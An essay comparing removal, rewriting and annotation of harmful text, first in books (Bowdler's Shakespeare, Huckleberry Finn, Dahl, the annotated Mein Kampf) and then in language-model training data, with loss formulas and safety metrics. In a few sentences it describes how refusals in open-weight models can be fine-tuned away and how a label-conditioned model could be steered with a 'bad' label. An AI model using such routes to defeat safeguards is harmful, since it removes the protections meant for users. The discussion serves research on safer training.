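# Removing, rewriting or annotating harmful material: what each does to what readers and language models learn

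## What do removing, rewriting and annotating do to a text and to its learner?

Removal, rewriting and annotation are three ways of treating harmful material before a learner sees it. Removal, which engineers usually call filtering, leaves the material out. Rewriting replaces its wording, either with something milder or with an explanation of what was wrong. Annotation keeps the original words and adds a label, a warning or a commentary. Publishers, librarians, archivists and teachers have long argued over these choices. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, now face them too, and their text collections are so large that automatic classifiers have to screen most of the material. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a survey of 55 technical reports, sorts developers' filters into eight strategies.

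### One encyclopaedia entry, three treatments

Suppose an encyclopaedia of 1890 has this entry on an invented people:

> OSKERS, a people of the Tamm coast, numbering some 40,000. They are an idle and thieving race, whose children cannot learn to count past twenty. They live by salting herring, which they sell at the autumn fair.

An editor preparing a new edition has several options for the middle sentence.

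| Treatment | What the middle of the entry becomes |
| --- | --- |
| Removal | Nothing. The herring follows directly on the population figure. |
| Milder rewriting | They are an easy-going people, whose children seldom attend school. |
| Explanatory rewriting | Travellers of the time called the Oskers lazy and dishonest, and denied that their children could learn arithmetic. None of this was true. |
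| Annotation | They are an idle and thieving race, whose children cannot learn to count past twenty. [Editor's note: This is false. Osker schools taught arithmetic, and officials spread the slander to justify closing them.] |

After the cut, a reader can still learn how many Oskers there were and what they lived on, but not that the editors of 1890 despised them. A historian of racism who relied on the new edition would misjudge the old one. Cutting the whole entry removes those remaining facts too. The volume then goes straight from osier to osmium, and someone who looks up the Oskers may conclude that the original editors had never heard of them. Neither cut is visible on the page. A row of dots or a black bar would show that something is missing, but not what it was.

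Milder rewriting is harder to detect than a cut, because it leaves no gap. It also attributes to the editors of 1890 a remark about school attendance that they never made and that may be false. The changes to Roald Dahl's children's books that caused a row in 2023 were mostly milder rewriting. Explanatory rewriting preserves the fact that people insulted the Oskers but loses the words they used. An alert reader will probably guess from the tone that someone wrote the new text later, but only a notice in the book would confirm it.

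Of the three methods, only annotation lets readers compare the editor's judgement with the original words. It also makes the editor's intervention visible. But everyone who opens the page, including Osker children, reads the insult. How much readers gain depends on the note. A label that says only "contains offensive language" doesn't identify which claims are false or explain why, whereas a critical edition, a full text published with scholarly notes that correct and explain it, can address every line.

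### How a language model learns from text

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far. Tokens are words or parts of words; one 12-word German sentence in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) comes to 27 tokens. The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, on a very large body of text taken mainly from the web. Jurafsky and Martin compare it to a parlour game in which a player guesses a passage word by word and hears the right answer after each miss. Each correction slightly changes the model's parameters, or weights (the numbers that determine its predictions), so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable.

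This procedure teaches a model both facts and prejudices. To predict the end of "The square root of 4 is", a model has to learn some arithmetic. If it reads "The professor said that he" often enough, it may come to associate professors with men. In the same way, a model that trains on the 1890 entry becomes a little more likely to connect Oskers with herring and with theft.

The quantity that training tries to reduce is the loss. For a document x with tokens x₁ to x_T it is

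L(x) = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every token in the document. (Jurafsky and Martin divide by T to get an average, which changes nothing here.) In their running example, a model reads "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08. If the text really continues with "all", that position adds 0.82 to the loss, using natural logarithms. If it continues with "that", the position adds 2.53. During pretraining the preceding tokens are always the true ones from the document, never the model's own earlier guesses, so a label placed at the top of a document is part of the context for whatever follows it.

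A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples. In instruction tuning, each example pairs a request with a good response, and only the response's tokens count towards the loss. Refusal training works the same way, using harmful requests and responses that decline them. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, someone asks how to obtain another person's social security number, and the response explains that this is illegal and offers no help. Many developers add preference training, which takes two responses to the same request and makes the better one more probable and the worse one less probable.

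If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can also download the model and fine-tune it, including on examples that undo its refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, call this the defining challenge for the safety of open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can at least screen its inputs and outputs.

### What each treatment does to the loss

Removing a document deletes all of its terms from the total. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) use an automatic scorer to rate every sentence, and a document contributes nothing to training if its average rating is at or below a threshold. Because the rule uses an average, one vicious sentence about the Oskers could easily survive in a long, sober article on the Tamm coast. In a three-sentence entry, the same sentence could cause the whole entry to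 be removed, including what it says about herring. Korbak and colleagues also hold the total amount of training fixed, so their model goes over the surviving documents more than once, which gives those documents extra weight.

A finer tool removes only the harmful tokens. If H is the set of their positions, the loss becomes

L(x) = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed only over positions t outside H

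*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) distinguishes two ways to filter harmful tokens. Loss masking leaves them in the text as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. The model isn't trained to predict "thieving", for example, but it still reads the word when predicting later words such as "herring". The other method replaces each harmful token with a placeholder. Masking keeps the context coherent, but the model may still form some internal representation of the material. Placeholders avoid that risk but leave gaps in the sentences.

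Rewriting keeps the form of the loss and changes the tokens. If x′ is the new version, then

L(x′) = − Σₜ log p(x′ₜ | x′₁, …, x′ₜ₋₁)

This document pushes the model towards "None of this was true" and not towards "thieving". The result now depends on the quality of x′, which for large collections is usually written by another language model. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite harmful web pages to explain the danger, requiring each sentence to be safe when read alone. One example turns a museum-style caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation between a child and a parent. The opening lines of the conversation omit the town and the year, and describe the victims hanging from trees, a detail that is not in the caption. The team rewrote the worst pages more drastically, as dialogues in which one speaker makes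 a harmful request and the other refuses and explains why. This brings a form of refusal training into pretraining.

Annotation leaves every original token in place and adds a label c to the context:

L(x | c) = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The model still learns to produce "thieving", but as something that follows c. Korbak and colleagues put one of two labels, in effect "good" or "bad", before every sentence, and later prompt the model with the "good" label to generate text. Their full loss also includes a term for predicting the label, which should train the model to tell which label fits a sentence. Maini and colleagues instead insert a warning tag at a random 5% of the positions in an unsafe passage. Annotations can also be written as prose. In one set-up in *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of false facts implanted in models, every document opens with a statement that it is synthetic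 and meant to instil a falsehood.

The position of a note matters more in training a model than on a printed page, where a person who reaches a footnote can go back and reconsider the sentence above it. In the loss, each token is predicted only from the tokens before it, so a note after the Osker sentence does not change the terms for "idle and thieving". It adds new terms, from which the model may learn that a rebuttal tends to follow such sentences. The formula also does not determine how the model behaves when there is no label. The same weights produce labelled and unlabelled text, and how much carries over from one to the other has to be measured.

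### Technical knowledge, abuse and false claims

"Harmful" covers several kinds of material, and the Osker sentence contains two of them. "Idle and thieving" is abuse. The remark about counting is a false claim, and it would still be false if it were worded politely. If the entry also gave the recipe for a poison that Oskers put on their arrows, it would contain a third kind, technical knowledge that enables harm, which can be true and inoffensive.

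Technical knowledge of this kind is precise, and O'Brien and colleagues suppose that a model acquires it from only a small part of its training documents. This makes it easier to define what a filter should remove. They target biology text relevant to weapons. Rathi and Radford use medicine as a harmless stand-in, and try to produce a model that knows biology (a retained domain) but not medicine (the target domain). The hard cases are near the border between target and retained domains, since a fact about how a virus spreads is useful for making vaccines as well as weapons.

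Hateful or abusive expression requires no special knowledge. Korbak and colleagues borrow a definition of toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. A model can produce such comments from ordinary vocabulary. Rathi and Radford point out that training data with no toxic text would still contain the same words in innocent settings. O'Brien and colleagues class both toxicity and compliance with harmful requests as propensities, or tendencies to behave in a certain way. There may be no particular fact that could be left out of the training data to prevent such behavior.

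False claims differ from both because they can be corrected with a true statement as well as deleted. They are also easy to miss. A classifier built to catch insults is unlikely to flag a calm sentence about how far Osker children can count. The damage may also appear in tasks that don't ask about the claim. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, therefore test separately whether a model repeats a falsehood when asked about it directly and whether the falsehood alters a later choice in a card game that depends on knowing capital cities.

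### Knowledge, refusal and recovery

Researchers can judge a treatment by testing what the learner knows afterwards. They can quiz human readers, and they can give a model multiple-choice questions or measure its loss on articles it has not seen. Rathi and Radford consider a filter good if it leaves the model with a high loss on medical papers and a low loss on biology papers. A filter that raised both losses would have made the model worse in general.

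How a model responds to harmful requests is a separate outcome, and the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model carries out. *ACTR* (2026), a paper on the safety of multilingual models, defines it for a set of N requests Q₁ to Q_N as

ASR = (1/N) Σᵢ I(Qᵢ)

where I(Qᵢ) is 1 if the response fulfils the harmful intent and 0 if the model refuses. Twelve fulfilled requests out of a hundred make a rate of 12%. A judge, often another language model, decides each case. Testing a model straight after pretraining takes an adjustment, because it has not yet learned to treat a request as something to answer. Maini and colleagues turn the requests into unfinished texts and check how the model completes them.

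The rate can confuse a model's willingness to answer with its ability to do so. A model that agrees to explain the arrow poison and then produces nonsense has neither refused nor done what the user wanted, and the definition doesn't clearly cover this case. If a judge counts such a reply as a failed attack, a model that lacks the knowledge will appear to have refused.

Comparing rates from different studies is also unreliable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates can be compared only if they accurately estimate comparable things. That depends on the requests, the standard for success and the conditions of the attack, including the number of attempts. The number of attempts alone can have a larger effect than everything else. A model that complies with a request one time in a hundred will comply at least once in 50 independent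 tries about 40% of the time. Differences between treatments within one experiment, with the same requests and the same judge, are much safer to interpret.

Learners can sometimes recover what someone removed. A reader of the new encyclopaedia can find the 1890 volume in a library. A model's user can paste the missing text into the prompt, and the model can then draw on it for the length of the conversation with no change to its weights. Jurafsky and Martin call this in-context learning. Someone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model on the missing material. Tamper resistance is the amount of such training, in steps or tokens, that it takes to undo a safeguard. Researchers use the same measure for unlearning, which is training meant to suppress knowledge a model already has. Annotation removes nothing, so there is less to recover. With a model like that of Korbak and colleagues,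 an attacker who can choose the label might simply put "bad" at the start of the prompt.

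## What happens when publishers rewrite offensive books?

The verb "to bowdlerize" means to cut or soften whatever in a text might offend. It comes from Thomas Bowdler, an English physician whose sister began the edition of Shakespeare that made the name notorious. Two centuries later, an American edition of *Huckleberry Finn* (2011) and the British edits to Roald Dahl's children's books (2023) set off much the same quarrel, though the publishers differed considerably in how open they were about their changes.

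### The Bowdlers' Shakespeare

Henrietta Maria Bowdler published *The Family Shakespeare* anonymously in 1807, with twenty plays in four volumes. Her brother Thomas published a version under his own name in 1818, with 36 plays in ten volumes. When they were children, their father had read Shakespeare aloud and skipped the improper parts without anyone noticing. Yarn, in *The sanitized Shakespeare of Mary Lamb and Henrietta Bowdler*, describes the edition as an attempt to reproduce those readings in print. In the preface to an 1843 copy at the Claremont Colleges Library, Thomas imagines a father reading to his family on a winter's evening without the danger of meeting words that would "raise a blush on the cheek of modesty".

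The Bowdlers mostly cut passages. Their first edition left out about a tenth of Shakespeare's text, according to Smithsonian Magazine, and dropped a prostitute from *Henry IV, Part 2* altogether. They rewrote lines where a cut would have left a gap. They changed "God!" to "Heavens!", and "the prick of noon" in *Romeo and Juliet* to "the point of noon". At the start of *Othello*, Iago wakes Desdemona's father with the news that "your daughter and the Moor are now making the beast with two backs". In Bowdler's version they "are now together", which is less alarming. Bowdler also cut Iago's taunt about "an old black ram" and a "white ewe", as the First Amendment Encyclopedia notes. He was targeting the sex, but this cut also removed some of the plainest racism in the play.

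Unlike the Bowdler children, buyers of the book knew that they were getting an incomplete Shakespeare. Senate House Library's *The Family Shakespeare* quotes Henrietta's preface, in which she announces the omissions and admits to replacing a few obsolete words with common ones. She used no notes, so her readers could not see where the cuts were. Thomas promised on the 1818 title page that "nothing is added to the original text", but this was untrue, because the text includes the phrase "are now together", which Shakespeare did not write.

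Some critics thought even this much candour was a mistake. Yarn quotes a reviewer of *Tales from Shakespeare*, Charles and Mary Lamb's 1807 prose retellings, who complained that telling girls about improper passages would only make them curious. The reviewer was no doubt right about that. When the men in Emily Dickinson's Shakespeare club offered to mark the questionable lines in everyone's copy, the women refused and said they would read everything. But avoiding such curiosity is a poor reason to deceive people about what they are reading.

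The best argument for the Bowdlers is that they gave Shakespeare to people who would otherwise have gone without, above all girls and young women. New printings appeared every few years into the 1880s, and in 1894 the poet Swinburne wrote that nobody had done Shakespeare better service. But the cuts damaged some of the plays. Thomas restored the drunken Porter's speech in *Macbeth*, which Henrietta had cut, but trimmed it so heavily that UNC Libraries call the result almost unintelligible. He had doubts about *Othello* even after his own cuts, so he fell back on restricting who read it, advising families who still found it improper to move it "from the parlour to the cabinet", where an adult could read it alone.

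Bowdler's critics have sometimes been careless with the text too. The columnist William Safire, among others, blamed him for changing Lady Macbeth's "Out, damned spot!" to "Out, crimson spot!". Davies (2009) points out in *How Not to Bowdlerize* that he made no such change. Readers can check this in the 1818 edition, but only because libraries kept it.

### One word in *Huckleberry Finn*

Alan Gribben, a Twain scholar at Auburn University at Montgomery, Alabama, edited *Tom Sawyer* and *Huckleberry Finn* as a single volume for NewSouth Books, a small local press. In *Huckleberry Finn* he replaced a slur for Black people with "slave" all 219 times. He also changed "Injun Joe" to "Indian Joe" and "half-breed" to "half-blood", a term he thought had gained "a degree of panache" from Harry Potter. In January 2011 Thomas Wortham of UCLA, also a Twain scholar, compared Gribben to Thomas Bowdler,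 who had published an expurgated Shakespeare.

In *An excerpt from the editor's introduction*, Gribben (2011) lists and explains these changes and refers scholars to other editions. The University of Georgia Press' *Mark Twain's Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (2012), the sales page for a later paperback, also mentions the substitution. Even with such full disclosure, a reader cannot undo the change, because Twain used the word "slave" too and the text does not mark which uses are his and which are Gribben's. In chapter 31, for instance, Twain has Huck wonder whether Jim would be better off as a slave at home.

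Replacing the slur with "slave" changes some lines more than others. In chapter 32 Huck invents a steamboat explosion and tells Aunt Sally that it hurt nobody but killed a slave (the original has the slur). She answers, "Well, it's lucky; because sometimes people do get hurt." The joke still works, because she still doesn't count the dead man as a person. But "slave" describes a legal status, while the slur expresses contempt for a race. The replacement therefore fits badly earlier in the book, when Huck's drunken father rages about a free Black professor from Ohio and uses the slur for him, because he hates the man precisely for not being a slave. Gribben calls "slave" the closest word in meaning but concedes that the text loses some of its sting.

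Gribben's main reason was that schools had stopped teaching the book. Teachers told him during a 2009 lecture tour of Alabama libraries that they would love to assign Twain but no longer could. In Jenkinson, *‘Sivilizing’ Mark Twain*, an interview from about a decade after the edition, Gribben also recalls "mass absenteeism" whenever a survey course reached the novel. At least half the students were Black. In a commentary partly reprinted by MPR News in *Another take on the Twain debate* (2011), the Black scholar Boyce Watkins wrote that as a teenager he would not have enjoyed hearing a teacher say the word 219 times in front of white classmates. These are personal accounts, not surveys, but they come from the people the original text was supposed to educate. Students learn nothing from a book that schools won't assign, and little more if they skip the classes on it.

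The blogger Kevin Drum thought most high-school teachers could either teach a bowdlerized *Huckleberry Finn* or not teach it at all. Mother Jones' *Black Writers and English Teachers on Huck Finn* gives a counterexample. Tadd Scott, a Black teacher at a mostly non-white school, assigned the original and had students skip the n-word when they read aloud. Gribben did much the same in his lectures for years. This spares students the humiliation of hearing the word in class, but they still see it when they read on their own, and it doesn't help a teacher whose district has dropped the book.

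Critics objected that the edition hides the past. Wortham told Publishers Weekly (2011) that Gribben's book would not lead children to ask why a boy like Huck would use such language. David Wall Rice of Morehouse College, a historically Black college in Atlanta, told CBS News that the slurs help Americans to face racism. Gribben replied in Publishers Weekly (2011) that slavery and the racial attitudes of the 1840s are still on almost every page. That is true, and it answers the charge that he erased racism from the book. But it doesn't quite answer Wortham's point about how casually a likeable boy says the word, a habit students can't discuss if they never see it.

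Replacing offensive words can also leave a book's other problems in place. Stephen Railton, who prepared a rival edition with Twain's words unchanged, said in the University of Virginia's *What's new about Mark Twain's "Adventures of Huckleberry Finn"?* that the portrayal of Black characters is a problem whatever words Twain used. In the closing chapters, Tom and Huck turn the rescue of Jim, who is already free, into a game. A teacher who chooses the NewSouth text to avoid a difficult lesson will still encounter this portrayal.

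Nobody on either side measured what students learned from the two texts. Gribben told Jenkinson that sales had risen every year as more teachers became willing to try the edition, but he gave no figures.

Twain died in 1910, so nobody could ask him about the change. Gribben argues that he would have agreed to it, because he was a commercial writer who read drafts aloud to family and guests and watched their reactions. According to the National Endowment for the Humanities, Twain would change almost anything that threatened sales and gave the novelist William Dean Howells a free hand with his prose, but resented tampering by a mere editor. This suggests that he might well have accepted the change but disliked Gribben making it. Presumed consent is a weak defence, though, because it is so easy to invent. Gribben's better defence is that the edition took nothing away. At least a dozen others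 were in print, and NewSouth itself sold Twain's original wording in volumes with identical page numbers, so a class could use both.

### Roald Dahl's revisions and Puffin's

Puffin, Dahl's British publisher, could not use that defence in February 2023, when *The Daily Telegraph* compared older and newer printings of his children's books and found hundreds of differences. Puffin had made the changes with the Roald Dahl Story Company, which owns the rights and has belonged to Netflix since 2021, and with Inclusive Minds, a consultancy on representation in children's books. The Story Company said it wanted all children to be able to keep enjoying the stories. But the new texts were replacing the old ones. Anyone may print Twain's novels, which are out of copyright, whereas the rights holder decides which text of Dahl's books is in print in Britain until his copyrights there expire at the end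 of 2060.

Puffin partly disclosed the revision in a short note on the copyright page, where it said that it regularly reviewed the language of the books. The note didn't list the changes, and few children read copyright pages. A parent who bought *Matilda* would reasonably have assumed that Dahl wrote all of it.

Salman Rushdie called the edits "absurd censorship", and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also objected. Dahl's American publisher had no plans to make similar changes. On 24 February, about a week after the first reports, Puffin announced that it would also sell the unedited texts as the 17-title Roald Dahl Classic Collection. Publishers Weekly remarked that this should have been the plan all along. The collection has since been published, so British buyers can now choose between the versions, but only if they know that both exist, and Puffin put the distinguishing label on the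 old text rather than the altered one.

Dahl himself had revised *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* half a century earlier. The table compares his changes with two of Puffin's. The wordings come from The Conversation and The Week's *'Offensive' books that have been rewritten*.

| Book | Earlier text | Later text | Who changed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* | The Oompa-Loompas, Willy Wonka's factory workers, come from Africa and have "almost black" skin | They come from Loompaland and have "rosy-white" skin | Dahl, 1973 |
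| *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* | Augustus Gloop is "enormously fat" | He is "enormous" | Puffin and the Dahl company |
| *The Witches* | A witch in disguise may be a "cashier in a supermarket or typing letters for a businessman" | She may be a "top scientist or running a business" | Puffin and the Dahl company |

Puffin argued for the edits on the grounds that the books are for children who may be "navigating written content independently for the first time". This is a stronger case than Gribben's in one respect, because a child reading alone has no teacher to explain the text. Suzanne Nossel, then head of the writers' organisation PEN America, wanted to replace the edits with a preface explaining the setting in which Dahl wrote. A preface would serve parents and older readers well, but a seven-year-old is likely to skip it.

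The edits may not protect a fat child who reads the book. An "enormous" Augustus still falls into the chocolate river through greed, and the other characters still treat it as a fitting end, so the child will get the message. The change to *The Witches* is odder, because the old sentence wasn't an insult. In it, Dahl unintentionally showed which jobs he thought typical of women in 1983, and the new sentence attributes to him assumptions he did not have.

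The Oompa-Loompas are a much clearer case for intervention. In the 1964 text they are African "pygmies" whom Wonka has shipped to England to work in his factory. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the American civil rights organisation, objected. According to the history blog Process, Dahl said in 1973 that he had never thought the depiction racist, "but it did occur to the NAACP and others", and that this was why he revised the book. Karen Sands-O'Connor, a scholar of children's literature, adds in The Week that he acted under pressure from his publisher.

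An author's consent matters even when it is reluctant, because the author can refuse changes and write the new material. Dahl turned down some of his editors' requests, according to The Conversation. He also wrote new jokes for the revised chapter, in which Mrs Salt, a geography teacher, protests that there is no such place as Loompaland and Wonka responds by describing the whangdoodles that live there. If a hired editor had written this exchange, Puffin would have been selling someone else's jokes under Dahl's name.

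Heirs sometimes claim to know what the author would have done. Christopher Lofting, who approved cuts to his father's *Doctor Dolittle* books in the 1980s, wrote in an afterword that Hugh Lofting would have been appalled to give offence and would have been the first to make the changes. He may have been right, though no one can check. He did at least sign the claim and print it in the book, where readers could judge it.

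In other ways an author's revision is no better than an heir's. Dahl changed the workers' skin colour in the 1973 text, but they are still slaves whom Wonka smuggles out of their country in packing cases with air holes. For a historian, his revision does the same damage as Puffin's and is harder to notice, because he fitted the new passages to the old page layout and readers have little reason to suspect that Dahl's own words replaced an earlier version.

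### Letting a book go out of print

The novelist Philip Pullman thought that Puffin should leave the texts alone and let Dahl go out of print, as most children's authors eventually do. British children still read Anthony Buckeridge's Jennings stories widely in the 1970s, but the books are now found mainly in second-hand shops, and nobody had to edit them. Letting a book go out of print has an advantage over rewriting it, because the remaining copies are accurate and no new version replaces them. It also leaves more room for living writers.

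Dahl's books are unlikely to go out of print on their own. He was the sixth most borrowed children's author in British libraries in 2020/21, and Netflix reportedly paid £500 million for the company that owns the books. An owner can withdraw titles, as Dr. Seuss's estate did with six in 2021, but seldom has a reason to withdraw a bestseller. For a book that still sells, the practical options are to publish the old text, a new text or both. Readers have some influence over that choice. Hachette modernised the language of Enid Blyton's Famous Five stories but gave up in 2016 because the new versions were not popular.

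### The story and the evidence

Rewriting keeps stories in circulation. In rewritten editions, Charlie still inherits the factory and Huck still decides to help Jim, and generations of Victorian girls knew the plot of *Othello* from such editions. Keeping the story may be most of what matters to a child who wants to read it or a teacher who wants to discuss Twain's satire.

Rewriting an offensive book removes evidence of what people once found acceptable, and a partial edit can be more misleading than a thorough one. When the owners of the James Bond novels reissued them in 2023, they removed slurs against Black people. They also cut "except when they've drunk too much" from Bond's remark that African criminals were law-abiding. They kept demeaning descriptions of other ethnic minorities and much of the sexism. A disclaimer mentioned "a number of updates" without specifying them. A reader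 who took these texts as a guide to the 1950s would conclude that a popular British novelist was rude about Koreans and women but wrote carefully about Black people.

Someone who owns only the altered copy cannot correct that impression, and neither can a language model trained on rewritten web pages. Older criticism of a book also stops making sense to people who read the altered version. In *A Reply to Roald Dahl*, the children's author Eleanor Cameron objects that Wonka has brought the Oompa-Loompas over from Africa to serve him. A child who checks a current copy of *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* to see why Cameron was so angry will find no mention of Africa, and may well decide that she misread the book.

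## When should a harmful text be withheld, and when published with commentary?

The German state of Bavaria used its copyright in *Mein Kampf*, Adolf Hitler's mixture of memoir and political programme, to stop new editions. The copyright ran out at the end of 2015, and a week later a Munich research institute published the whole book with thousands of notes. In 2011 an American advisory board asked journals to leave the methods out of two unpublished papers on bird flu, but it changed its mind about four months later.

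Commentary can answer an argument or a prejudice, but it doesn't make instructions that work any less useful. This explains less of the difference between the two decisions than it seems to.

### Bavaria's copyright

Bavaria's finance ministry used copyright to block reprints of *Mein Kampf*, but the state never banned the book. Bavaria held the copyright because the American occupation authorities gave it the assets of the Nazi Party's publishing house after the Second World War. Old copies remained in libraries and second-hand bookshops, according to the Press Herald. German printers had produced about 12.5 million, Plöckinger says in *Mein Kampf* (2019), a lecture on the critical edition he helped edit. Anyone could also find the text online.

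In 2012, with the copyright on *Mein Kampf* nearing expiry, Bavaria promised €500,000 to the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich for a scholarly edition. The state withdrew its backing after its minister-president, Horst Seehofer, visited Israel. According to The Local, Seehofer said he couldn't ask a court to ban a neo-Nazi party and also put the state's coat of arms on *Mein Kampf*. The institute continued to work on the edition without the state's backing.

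Germany's justice ministers agreed that anyone who published Hitler's *Mein Kampf* without notes would face prosecution for incitement to hatred, but they reached no firm decision on annotated copies. About half a year after the critical edition came out, when it was already a bestseller, a far-right publisher in Leipzig tried to sell a reprint without notes. According to Plöckinger, the courts punished those responsible.

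### The notes around Hitler's text

The edition fills nearly 2,000 pages in two volumes and has more than 3,700 notes (newspapers often report 3,500). In *Statement Dr. Christian Hartmann*, the project's leader sorts the notes into ten kinds. Some check what Hitler claimed about his life, some trace his ideas to earlier writers, and others compare the text with what the Nazis did after 1933. Hartmann calls the result a *Gegenrede*, or speech in reply.

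In the annotated edition, Hitler's text appears only on the right-hand pages. Differences between printings are in the outer margin of those pages, and the main notes fill the left-hand page and the space below the text (Umbach's review, *Mein Kampf*, 2016). Plöckinger says the editors rejected the usual footnotes and endnotes because they wanted their version to stand level with Hitler's. One colleague called this encircling Hitler, a description Plöckinger found too military. Wirsching, the institute's director, says in *Hitler, Mein Kampf* (2017) that nobody can take in a page of Hitler's writing without noticing the commentary. With the commentary, the chapter on "Nation and Race" runs to 83 pages, compared with 33 in the original.

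Some of Hitler's claims are easy to correct. He wrote that he was almost always hungry during five years in Vienna, but according to Wirsching, an orphan's benefit and an inheritance gave him enough to live there without regular work.

The passage on poison gas is harder to annotate. Late in *Mein Kampf*, Hitler writes that if twelve or fifteen thousand "Hebrew corrupters of the people" had been gassed at the start of the First World War or during it, as German soldiers were, the millions of deaths at the front would not have been in vain. Readers often cite this passage as an announcement of the Holocaust. The historian Wolfgang Benz describes the note on it in *Hitler, Mein Kampf*, a collection of reviews and replies edited by Gestrich and Schaich (2017). The note first cites other violent anti-Jewish rhetoric and the reaction of Heinrich Himmler, later head of the SS, to the passage. It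 then explains that no plan to exterminate the Jews existed in the mid-1920s. Once in power, the Nazis at first aimed to exclude Jews from German society and drive them out. The aim of killing them developed gradually after Germany occupied Poland, and it grew stronger when Germany invaded the Soviet Union. The note then lists the stages of the murder and gives the number of victims.

Nothing in this note tells the reader that Hitler was wrong to want Jews dead, which the editors presumably thought unnecessary. It corrects a mistake about history that his opponents are at least as likely to make as his admirers. Someone who reads the passage alone may come away believing that the genocide followed a plan of 1926, or else that the threat was only talk. The note makes both readings difficult. (Benz had trouble finding the passage at all. The index entry for "poison gas" leads to the First World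 War, and only a sub-entry under "Jews" leads to the right page.)

### Objections from scholars

The literary scholar Jeremy Adler attacked the edition the day before it appeared, without having seen it. In his article, which Gestrich and Schaich reprint, he argues that a critical edition by definition serves its author's intentions, and that scholars reserve such editions for works like Homer or the Bible, so giving Hitler one honours him. "Absolute evil cannot be edited," Adler wrote. He also predicted that extremists would search the notes for new sources to support their prejudices.

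The editors complained that Adler hadn't looked at their work. But as Bahners (2017) points out in *An Unnecessary Undertaking*, Adler meant that no edition of the book could succeed, however good its notes. Ian Kershaw, Hitler's biographer, gave a better answer when he said that scholars regularly edit texts of this kind, including works by Stalin and Mussolini. The institute had edited the prison notes of Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz, in 1958, and it is hard to see how that served Höss's intentions. But Bahners is right that the comparison is limited. The editors conceded that very little resembled their project, because other editions of dictators' writings don't argue with the author at such length.

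Adler had a stronger case against the page design, which surrounds the main text with commentary. The edition's introduction cites the Talmud, which is printed the same way, as a precedent. Adler found the borrowing deeply offensive, and the Israeli historian Zimmermann (2017), in *On the Advantage and Disadvantage of the 2016 Model of 'Mein Kampf'*, called it bad taste at the least. The editors had been much more careful about the typeface. They gave up one they liked because its designer had become head of a Munich printing college in 1934 and had received a Nazi salute on taking up the post.

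Zimmermann's main objection is more serious for anyone who hopes that notes can neutralise a text. He fears that the Munich notes may persuade readers of the claims they are meant to rebut, citing Helmut von Gerlach, a German politician who read a pamphlet against antisemitism early in his career and concluded that the antisemites were right. Hitler accused the Jews of being a race that posed as a religion. The note on this begins with Jews who did not regard Jewishness as a religion, including some doctors who spoke of a Jewish "race", and mentions only at the end that most German Jews saw themselves as a religious community. All of this is accurate, but a reader who knows little about it could easily conclude that Hitler had a point. Another note treats whether Jews smell of garlic as a serious question and cites a recommendation in the Talmud to eat it. Hitler's claim that Jews were responsible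 for bringing Black soldiers into the Rhineland has no note.

These are faults in particular notes, and better editors could fix them. Putting the main fact first would help. Zimmermann would have preferred a short essay at the start of each chapter that rejected Hitler's prejudices outright, without going into detail. He can hardly object to annotation as such, since in 1994 he co-edited a Hebrew selection from the book with explanatory notes. Still, he judged that it would have been better if the Munich edition had never existed. His evidence is one anecdote and his own sense of how an average reader would react. The experiments discussed later are a better guide to how often corrections backfire.

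The historian Götz Aly complained, in a review that Gestrich and Schaich also include, that hundreds of notes were useless. When Hitler says that few Jews lived in Linz in his school days, for example, the note gives the figure of 587, which confirms he was right. Aly also thought that the editors proved at length that Hitler was a liar and a racist, which everyone knew, and said too little about why his promises appealed to so many Germans. For instance, the notes mostly don't discuss the chance to rise that Hitler offered poorer Germans. This seems the best criticism of the edition, because a commentary that leaves out what attracted people to an argument hasn't really answered it.

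### Jewish leaders, schools and sales

Jewish organisations disagreed about the project. Ronald Lauder, president of the World Jewish Congress, wanted the book "left in the poison cabinet of history", as JTA reports in *German scholars make their best-selling annotated version of Hitler's 'Mein Kampf' available*. Charlotte Knobloch, a Holocaust survivor who leads Munich's Jewish community, had helped persuade Seehofer to withdraw Bavaria's support. Germany's Central Council of Jews, which she had once headed, thought the edition would demystify the text. Wirsching accepts that some survivors will find any new edition intolerable and says others must respect this. But he argues that nobody could prevent the book from being printed once the copyright ended, and that explaining Nazism also serves its victims.

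Knobloch said that the book does not belong in the classroom, while the Central Council welcomed the edition as a teaching aid. They may have disagreed more in principle than in practice, since few teachers would assign two volumes that weigh five kilograms. Plöckinger, who teaches in a secondary school, never uses the whole book. He takes one or two themes and compares Hitler with other writers of the time, because he thinks the worst mistake is to suggest that Hitler was alone in Germany in holding these ideas. Aly wanted a shorter edition that printed long passages and invited questions. Either approach would suit a class better than the full edition, but Knobloch's objection to using the book in class would apply to both.

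The institute sold about 85,000 copies in the first year, according to The Jewish Chronicle, and the edition topped *Der Spiegel*'s non-fiction list for two weeks. In Newshub's *Adolf Hitler's manifesto Mein Kampf a surprise hit in Germany* (2017), the institute describes the buyers as mostly teachers and people interested in politics and history, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. Zimmermann suspected that the notes themselves attracted readers who were looking for secrets about Jews. The sales figures can't settle this, because they don't show what buyers learned from the book or even whether they read it. Gestrich and Schaich found very little research on whether neo-Nazis use *Mein Kampf* at all.

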